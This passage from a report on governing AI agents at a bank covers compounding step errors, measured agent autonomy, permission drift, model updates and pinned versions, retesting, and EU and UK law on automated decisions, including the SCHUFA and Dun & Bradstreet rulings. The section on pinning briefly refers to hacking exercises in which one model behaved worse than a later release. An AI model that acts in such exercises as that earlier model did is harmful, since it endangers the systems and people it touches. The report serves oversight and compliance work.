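For the payment agent's eight steps, each with a 1% error rate, the share of cases with at least one error is 1 − 0.923, or 7.7%, which gives the figure of about 770 cases a month mentioned earlier. At the same error rate, the share would be 18% with 20 steps and 63% with 100. To keep a 100-step agent down to 7.7%, the bank would need each step to be right 99.92% of the time.

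Real errors are related, which changes how many customers they affect. The agent takes 80,000 steps a month, so at a 1% error rate it makes 800 errors on average, however they are distributed. Those errors fall in just 100 cases if they all begin with a misreading at step 1 that makes the whole case wrong, and in 800 cases if no case has more than one error. The figure of 770 is therefore close to the largest number of customers affected, but most of those customers suffer only one error, perhaps just a follow-up on the wrong date.

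Errors can also be correlated across customers. If all errors were independent, the number of affected cases would stay between roughly 720 and 830 in most months, and the bank could plan for that. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors for 99 months, and in the hundredth a faulty model update makes every step wrong. The long-run error rate is still 1% per step, but 10,000 customers are affected at once. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) raises the same concern for whole industries, because many agents run on the same few models and one faulty update could cause failures across financial systems. Hsu and colleagues see a similar risk inside one bank when staff build many agents on a shared platform, where an overly broad set of credentials would affect all the agents at once.

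An agent can also catch some of its own mistakes, because each tool result goes back into its context. If it repairs half its errors before they matter, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the number of affected cases to about 390. If it repairs nine in ten, the number falls to about 80. But these figures assume that the agent detects every kind of error equally well. A model that has misread a customer's message may misread it again when it checks. After step 7, it can correct a letter only by sending another one.

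Even an accurate agent becomes harder to test as its chains of actions get longer. With three possible actions at each step, eight steps allow 6,561 different sequences and 20 steps allow nearly 3.5 billion. The results also become harder to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an evaluator can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but complex goals involve long plans and trade-offs that people struggle to assess directly.

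### How much autonomy people grant

The most detailed measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted 45 seconds or less. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

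People gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its stretches of work, versus 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks.

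A person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by the customers' agents. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were least involved in the tasks where errors have the most steps to build up. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower. About half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before using it, which takes less work than checking a repayment plan.

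By August, Claude Code had more freedom to act. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to stress how little the requests achieved.

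Firms that run agents in their business seem more cautious, although the evidence is older. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Hardly any financial firms in the more recent British survey had agents with broad autonomy, which also suggests caution.

Agents' authority is growing as well. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein's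 method was part of a monitoring trial with Britain's financial authorities.

### Is autonomy the firm's choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the model can do. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and task, would work at each of the five levels. Likewise, if the bank programmed the payment agent's scaffold to hold every tool call until an employee approved it, the agent would drop to level 1, even with a more capable model.

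Anthropic partly disagrees, describing autonomy as something that emerges from the model, the user and the product together. Its data support this view, since Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent at level 3 or 4 often has to recognise when to consult someone, so two models in the same scaffold can have different amounts of autonomy. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

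The test they propose also weakens the claim. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. The less help the agent needs, the higher its level, so a better model would raise the level even if nobody had changed the design.

A model's capability does not by itself determine how autonomously it works. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew smoothly rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' trust and changes to the product also played a part. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an earlier scale on which higher autonomy becomes achievable as models improve. Even on that scale, a more capable model only makes a higher level possible, and the firm still decides whether to use it.

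Suppliers also influence how autonomous an agent is. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in August 2026, individual users and small teams who had set no preference got a more autonomous agent. Large business customers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default as well.

A firm can set only a ceiling on an agent's autonomy, and only if it enforces that ceiling through permissions, not just instructions. Below the ceiling, the autonomy the agent actually exercises depends on the model, the supplier's settings and employees' habits. Hsu and colleagues therefore grade an agent on evidence of how people use it. If employees approve everything by reflex, the agent gets the same grade as if they were only standing by to help.

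### Permissions that widen in use

A ceiling can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Employees grant a permission for one task, find it convenient and leave it in place for the next. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let it run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Permission to run Python programs, for example, in practice lets Claude Code do almost anything the user's computer allows.

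These users were mostly programmers setting their own rules. A bank that manages permissions centrally should drift more slowly, but it can still drift. Suppose the payment team lets its agent read accounts and suspend fees. The complaints team then borrows the agent and adds a tool for paying compensation. Each team has approved something reasonable, and the bank now has an agent that can read a customer's complaint, decide that it is justified and pay her. Hsu and colleagues describe the same effect when one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although no single agent could do all three.

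Feng and colleagues propose certificates as a partial remedy. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, so the complaints team's addition would prompt a fresh review. But a certificate tied to the list of tools would not prompt one when employees use an unchanged permission for more and more kinds of case. Hsu and colleagues include expiring credentials among their controls. These would help if the person renewing them had to check what the agent had been using them for.

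## Adaptiveness: how a deployed system changes without being retrained

An agent's behaviour and its permissions can change independently, so an agent may start to act differently even though the bank has left every permission alone. The EU's AI Act allows for this by defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's guidelines on the definition explain adaptiveness as self-learning, which lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input can lead to a different result. Because of the word "may", software that never changes after launch can still count as an AI system.

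Self-learning is only a small part of how an AI agent can change after deployment. The payment agent's parameters stay fixed whatever its customers write, so under a strict definition it may not be adaptive. Yet it could offer a customer six months to catch up in June and an identical customer twelve months in October, because the supplier has replaced the model or an employee has edited the instructions. The bank has to answer for both decisions, so it needs a broader definition. Here, adaptiveness means any change in a system's behaviour after a firm puts it into use, and drift means a change that nobody intended or approved.

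### Six routes of change

| Route | Example at the invented bank | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in the weights | The affordability score adjusts its weights every night to fit the latest repayments. | Software, on a schedule the bank has set |
| A supplier's model update | The supplier replaces the language model with a newer release, and the agent starts to prefer longer plans. | The supplier |
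| Stored memory | In June the agent notes that a customer dislikes phone calls. In September it skips a call that she needed. | The agent |
| New documents or tools | A team adds a revised hardship policy to the files the agent searches. | The team that owns the files |
| Edited instructions | An employee adds "keep letters short", and the agent stops explaining how fees work. | The bank's staff |
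| A changed environment | A large factory closes, and many more customers write about sudden job loss. | Nobody at the bank |

Only the nightly adjustment of the score clearly fits the Commission's description. Memory is borderline because the model's parameters stay the same, but the agent as a whole stores what it learns from customers and uses it later.

A bank's usual change controls work best for edited instructions and new tools, since an employee makes the change on a particular day and a colleague can review it first. Memory grows too fast for this kind of review. If the agent writes one note per case, it adds 10,000 notes a month, and any of them may affect a later decision. A change in the environment does not alter the software. The day after the factory closes, every file and setting at the bank may be the same as before, while the agent receives a kind of case that was rare in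 testing.

The controls around an agent can change too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, lists changes to safeguards and human oversight alongside changes to the model and the software around it. If the bank halves the staff who check referrals to collections, more mistaken referrals may reach customers even though the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

### Random variation between runs

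An agent can also treat the same case in two different ways on the same day, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The agent has not changed, since the probabilities are the same both times.

Suppose the agent offers a certain customer a six-month plan in 90% of runs and a twelve-month plan in the rest. Two runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if the system has not changed. Now suppose a model update lowers the share of six-month plans to 60%. One run before the update and one after it would differ 42% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence either way. With 50 runs on each side, the bank would expect about 45 six-month plans before the update and 30 after it, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

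Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured how much variation this removes by writing 32 financial cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing, and running them repeatedly. Across 320 runs with the temperature at zero, a small model on Han's own computer gave the same verdict every time it repeated a case. When Han did not fix the temperature and the other settings that affect randomness, an average of 83% of runs matched the most common verdict for their case.

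Models hosted by a supplier did not always repeat their verdicts. One of Anthropic's smaller models, with the temperature at zero, departed from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs. A larger one, Claude Opus 5, did so in 1 of 960 runs on the supplier's default settings, when it referred a clear credit approval to a human, citing a single late payment. Han treats these cases as counterexamples and does not estimate rates from them. They show that a bank cannot rely on a hosted model to repeat its verdicts exactly, though the larger model's verdicts were very stable.

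### Why a test result expires

Suppose the bank runs its agent on 300 test cases and finds no serious failure, such as a plan the customer cannot afford. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that 300 independent cases all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

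(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 100 failures in a month of 10,000 cases. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so the bank would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower it to 10 failures a month. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

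This bound holds only if the bank is still using the system it tested, and tested it on a random sample of the cases it handles. An update breaks the first condition. Suppose the new version acts differently in 1,000 of 10,000 cases. The old tests still bound the number of failures in the other 9,000, but they provide no information about the 1,000 that changed, and the bank doesn't know which cases those are.

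A changed environment breaks the second condition even if the software stays the same. Suppose 15 of the 300 test cases involved sudden job loss, and the agent handled all of them well. Fifteen cases without a failure support an upper bound of only about 18% on the failure rate for such cases. That matters little while they are rare, but if the factory closure raises their number to 4,000 a month, the bound allows more than 700 failures a month among them.

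The bank can restore the bound by testing again, preferably on new cases. If staff adjust the instructions until the agent passes the same 300, those cases stop being a fair sample and the calculation no longer holds.

### Decisions before and after an update

In an early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Both versions are long obsolete, but the programming result is still instructive. A scaffold that passed the June answers straight to another program would have failed, even if the code inside the marks was no worse.

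Han looked for similar changes in financial decisions by running the 32 cases three times each on four successive releases of Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days. The second release's most common verdict matched the first's in every case, and the third's matched in 29 of 32. All the changed verdicts became more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", so the newer releases may have been better. The fourth release differed from the first in a different set of cases, so a bank could not have used one update to predict which decisions the next would change.

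Random variation probably does not explain these changes, because Claude Opus 5 rarely departed from its own verdicts. But the sample is small, and three changes out of 32 are compatible with a true share from about 2% to 25%.

Decisions can change even when a model has no randomness. Han fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the payment agent's affordability score, to records of real applicants for home-equity credit. The first version used 5,808 records and a refreshed version used 7,745, with the same code and cut-offs. On 1,937 further applicants, the two versions ranked risk almost equally well (0.7901 and 0.7899 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the decision changed for 23 of them. One applicant's predicted risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the 0.55 cut-off for denial, so a denial became a referral to a human.

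All 23 applicants had started close to a cut-off. They made up only 1.2% of the total, but at the invented bank's volume that would be about 119 customers a month. A check of overall accuracy would have missed them.

Rearranging the software around a model can have a larger effect. Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten, both built on the same small model with the temperature set to zero. Each arrangement gave the same verdict on a given case in every run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Consistency is also a poor measure of quality. A chain of 40 agents gave more repeatable verdicts than a chain of five, partly because it escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including ones that a single agent had cleared.

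In a test on 32 real credit applications, a single small model at temperature zero produced word-for-word identical output in every run, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the first scoring model had denied. A bank that monitored only repeatability would have recorded a perfect result. Han ran most of the tests of chains on models far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and larger models may be less prone to this failure.

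### Approving an agent again after a change

Banks often retest models on a schedule, and Han argues that agents also need a new approval whenever something material changes. Current US guidance on model validation excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues turn Han's idea into a procedure. The bank records what its agent can reliably do within stated limits and which changes would cancel that claim. These changes include a new area of work, more consequential actions, wider access, the loss of an important control, and a change to the model or scaffold that could alter tested behaviour. In their example, when a supplier releases a new model version, the approval of a bank's payment agent lapses until staff retest it, and the responsible committee can see the lapse the same day.

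The payment agent would need frequent testing under such a rule. If its model, tools and instructions each changed twice a month, and every change required 300 fresh cases, staff would have to judge 1,800 cases a month, which would take 300 hours at ten minutes each. Hsu and colleagues allow a smaller retest for some changes and none for others, but they list which changes need a full test as an unresolved question.

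When a system's behaviour changes because of its memory or a changed environment, there is no single event to react to, so Hsu and colleagues add a time limit on approval. In their two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, approval lasts one month at most. The bank could also set its own triggers, such as a doubling in the share of customers who mention job loss. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk still remains between tests.

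When a supplier hosts the model, the bank may not learn of every change. Han warns that suppliers can alter a model's parameters and the hidden instructions around it on their own schedule, although the Opus experiment compared openly numbered releases and found no evidence of secret changes within one. The bank can partly protect itself by running the same cases every day and looking for changed verdicts. If an update alters 1% of decisions and random variation is negligible, a daily set of 32 cases would show no changed verdicts nearly three quarters of the time, while a set of 300 would show at least one 95% of the time.

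### Pinned versions

A bank can reduce surprises by pinning the model, which means requesting one dated release from the supplier instead of whichever is newest. The bank then chooses when to switch and can test the new release first. Pinning does not stop changes in memory, documents or customers, and it also preserves the model's faults. A firm that had pinned Mythos 5, for example, would have missed Opus 5.5, which behaved better in the hacking exercises described earlier.

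Pinning a named release also does not fully fix a model's behaviour. The smaller Anthropic model that changed its verdict once in 320 runs was a pinned release. Suppliers can withdraw settings too. Han found that Claude Opus 5 now rejects any request to set the temperature to zero, and that Anthropic has never let customers fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random picks. If a supplier retires a release, every bank that pinned it has to move at about the same time.

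Full control requires the bank to run a model on its own computers and keep a copy. Han recommends this where a supplier will not provide what would be needed for a later check. Alternatively, the bank can give the agent less authority, for instance by letting it recommend repayment plans while an employee decides.

### Records that allow a replay

Six months after a decision, an auditor may ask why a customer got a plan that she could not afford. Han lists what the bank would need in order to replay the decision:

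- the model itself, with its temperature and random seed
- the exact inputs to each tool and the results
- everything that one agent passed to another
- the policy limits in force at the time

The credit experiment shows why the model belongs on this list. If the bank had kept only the refreshed version, an auditor who reran the denied applicant's case would have got a referral and an explanation of a decision the bank never made. With the old version, Han reproduced the denial and could test the reasons for it. Three separate changes to the applicant's details each brought the risk below 0.55, as expected from those reasons.

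A bank that uses a hosted model can keep everything on the list except the model. It can run the old inputs through the current release, but the result shows only what the agent would do now. Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the evidence a decision requires and the evidence the firm has kept. The gap grows with the agent's authority, because denying credit requires stronger evidence than summarising a file.

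The remaining records are still useful. If the payment agent entered £800 in the affordability score where the accounts showed £300, an auditor could find the mistake in the stored tool call without rerunning the agent, but could not tell why the model produced £800, even if the agent had recorded a reason. Long chains of agents are more work to audit because the auditor needs the record of every handover. If one agent summarises a customer's income incorrectly and the bank keeps only the final letter, nobody can trace the error to its source.

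### Planned changes to medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices also want to improve AI software after a regulator has cleared it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

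A manufacturer of software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke might plan to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer might also commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. The plan works because the manufacturer knows what it will change, decides when to change it and has a clear measure of success.

The bank using the payment agent could meet some of these conditions. It could describe how it will edit instructions, add documents and test the results. It cannot describe the supplier's next model, but it could commit to letting no new release deal with customers until that release has passed 300 fresh cases. This resembles the testing part of an FDA plan without the description of the change, but it is weaker. A release that passes every case could still fail 100 times a month, and staff test for the failures they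 can think of, while a new model may combine permitted steps in a way nobody has considered.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If the invented bank operated in the EU, its payment agent might also count as high-risk, since it assesses whether customers can afford to repay. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

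Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that a later change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. Article 43 exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

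Schnurr tests the rule on a tool that ranks job applicants. Its supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to define the expected changes broadly, since an assessment that named a single release could force the bank to reassess the tool with every update. But an assessment that allowed for "any model update from our supplier" would make the rule almost meaningless.

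When a modified product needs a new assessment, EU product guidance lets firms skip tests on anything the modification did not affect. This helps when a manufacturer has replaced one part of a machine, but the scattered changes in Han's Opus experiment suggest that it is hard to tell what an update to a language model leaves unaffected.

Small changes present the opposite problem, because each one alone may not count as substantial. The payment agent's notes about customers would probably be among them. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have added up to a major one, though this would add to firms' compliance costs. He also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, so that firms are not afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies that would benefit from that reading, including Apple,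 Booking.com and Microsoft, but he also discusses the risk of gradual drift.

An approved change to one system can also cause problems in others that use its output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, as its change plan allows, and its scores become more accurate. The alarm system now receives scores on a different scale from the ones it was tested with and may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed the alarm system itself. At the invented bank, a refreshed affordability score could cause the payment agent to make errors in the same way.

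A bank could specify what must stay the same instead of listing what may change. For the payment agent, it might fix the available tools, the limit on fee suspensions, the kinds of customer and the pass mark in testing, and stop the agent whenever one of these conditions no longer holds. This resembles the approach of Hsu and colleagues, in which a claim about an agent lapses as soon as the agent operates outside the stated limits. Fixing conditions works better than listing permitted changes when an agent changes unpredictably, but it depends on someone noticing that a condition no longer holds.

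A plan or a set of limits does not help if nobody has assessed the system for the way it is being used. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and some of them start using it to compare job candidates. Loan officers at a bank might do the same with applicants. The software has not changed and no manager has approved a high-risk use, so there is no original assessment to compare the new use with. An agent could also start such a use by itself while pursuing a broader task. Schnurr concludes that the Act's current wording does not fit this case well, and asks the Commission to clarify in its planned guidelines who would be responsible.

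## Laws on automated decisions about individuals

The AI Act regulates systems and the firms that supply or use them, while data protection law gives rights to the people a system affects. A customer can rely on those rights even if nobody has assessed the payment agent under the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions in Article 22. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced that article, and the United States has older rules on refusing credit. Legislators wrote most of these rules for decisions made at a recognisable moment, such as when a lender approves or refuses a loan, but an agent that takes eight steps per customer may have several such moments or none.

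### Article 22, element by element

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that both is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The GDPR does not define the term "decision". According to Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, a decision may include a measure, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example.

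The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a person takes a real part. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an employee who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not take a real part in the decision.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when a bank terminates a loan. Refusing credit is the standard example of a similarly significant effect. If the payment agent refers a customer to collections or rejects every repayment plan she could afford, that probably qualifies too, but the wording of a friendly reminder does not.

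Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent. Where a firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on special categories of data, such as health data.

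The invented bank would struggle to rely on the contract exception. It has a loan contract with the customer, but bank employees have handled payment difficulties for decades, so automation is hardly necessary. Consent would also be hard to rely on, because it must be freely given. A customer who is behind on her loan may not feel free to refuse the only quick route to help, so the bank would have to offer an equally good route through an employee.

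In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would list the situations in which firms may take automated decisions, rather than set out a right. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have taken the decision, which would remove the bank's main difficulty. The new wording will have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it.

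### When a credit score is already the decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided on the contracts.

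The German court that referred the case thought this argument would leave OQ without an explanation of her score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. As the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply therefore falls on the scoring company and not just on the lender. The court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

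The CJEU set no figure for how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case. The same score could count as a decision if a lender nearly always follows it, but only as information if a lender often overrides it.

### Britain's replacement rules

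In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

The new articles are part of the British version of the GDPR, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, a firm must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the firm must tell them about it and enable them to make representations,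 obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

A firm no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses special category data.

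That exception matters more for the payment agent than for most credit systems. A lender can leave illness off a loan application form, but customers who explain why they cannot pay often mention it. A significant decision based even partly on such information needs the customer's explicit consent. Without consent, the bank must show that the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly messages mentioned health, the bank could send those cases to employees, but it would first have to detect them. A filter that missed 5% of them would leave 150 cases a month that the agent might decide unlawfully.

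The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about the new articles in spring 2026. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final version as forthcoming. The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. Automatically applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not count. The bank's warning-letter script is therefore probably outside the rules, while the payment agent's choice of a plan is inside them.

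The ICO has said less about agents specifically. In October 2026 it asked firms for evidence on how they handle personal data in agentic AI. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts five requests on automated decisions, including one on how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent takes in several stages. The ICO is still working out how the law applies to agents, but its Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

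### Which of the eight steps is the decision?

The table applies the European and British tests to the payment agent.

| Step | What it settles | Is it a decision about the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the message | What the customer seems to want | Usually preparation |
| 2. Look up the accounts | Which facts the agent has | No |
| 3. Assess her circumstances | How serious and lasting her difficulty is | Yes, if the later steps largely follow from it |
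| 4. Call the affordability score | The estimated chance that she will fail to keep up a plan | Yes, if the choice of plan draws strongly on it |
| 5. Choose a plan | What she pays and for how long | Yes, and probably a significant one |
| 6. Suspend fees or refer to collections | Whether she gets relief or faces enforcement | Yes. A referral is almost certainly significant |
| 7. Write to her | How she learns of the outcome | No, though a wrong letter can do harm |
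| 8. Schedule a follow-up | When the bank looks at her case again | Rarely, unless the delay costs her something |

The important judgement may come before step 5, the obvious candidate for the decision. Suppose the agent concludes at step 3 that a customer is unlikely to find work this year. It enters a low income in the affordability score, every plan fails, and step 6 will almost certainly end in a referral. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the assessment at step 3 could be the decision, even though it appears only as a sentence in the agent's working notes.

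In SCHUFA, it mattered which step counted as the decision because two companies were involved, and otherwise neither could have explained the result. Here, one bank runs all eight steps, so it owes the customer the same duties whichever step counts as the decision. But the choice of step affects where an employee has to intervene and what the bank has to explain. The bank would be wise to treat steps 3 to 6 as a single decision taken in stages. It would then keep the agent's assessment with the record of the outcome and tell the customer about both.

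A fixed rule can hide an agent's role in a decision. Suppose the bank suspends fees for every customer with less than £400 a month left over. On the ICO's reasoning, the system makes no separate decision when it applies this rule, because a person set it. But if the agent uses a customer's rambling account of her rent and childcare to work out what she has left, it has evaluated her finances, and that evaluation determines whether the bank suspends her fees.

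### Does an employee's click make the decision human?

An employee at the invented bank must approve every referral to collections. According to the ICO's draft guidance, her involvement is meaningful if she reviews each decision before the bank applies it to the customer, has the authority to change it, takes the relevant data into account and understands the system's logic and limits. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either.

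The bank can easily meet these conditions for a few cases, but meeting them for many takes a lot of staff time. If the agent proposes 50 referrals a month and each takes ten minutes to review, the work takes just over eight hours. Reviewing all 10,000 plans would take 1,667 hours, the work of about 11 full-time employees. If the bank reviews only 5% of the plans, the other 9,500 decisions remain solely automated. Spending 20 seconds on each plan would cut the total to 56 hours, but that is too little time to open a customer's accounts and read her messages.

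The information the employee sees matters as much as the time she has. If her screen shows only the agent's summary and a button, she depends on the agent's assessment much as the lender depended on SCHUFA's score. She needs the original message, the account records and a practical way to choose a different outcome. The bank can also check how often she chooses one. If 7.7% of 600 referrals a year contain an error, about 46 referrals are wrong each year. An employee who has never changed one is probably not reviewing them in the sense the ICO means.

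Firms seem to get meaningful human involvement wrong fairly often. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate part of recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

A genuine review also takes the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D, so the customer loses the right under those articles to contest it. That makes sense if the employee catches the agent's mistakes. But a review can meet all of the ICO's conditions and still miss mistakes, and the customer is then worse protected than if the bank had left the decision to the agent.

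### The duty to explain: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU explained what this requires in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator had refused the customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her meaningful information about that assessment.

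In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company making an automated decision about a person must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, clearly enough for them to understand and challenge the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough.

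A company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision simply by citing trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the disputed material can go to a court in closed proceedings. The court or the data protection authority then weighs the company's secrets against the person's right to know. The case also raised the question of how to verify an explanation. *Opinion of Advocate General* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the advice the court received before it ruled, examined how to check that the information is accurate and consistent with the person's rating.

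### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

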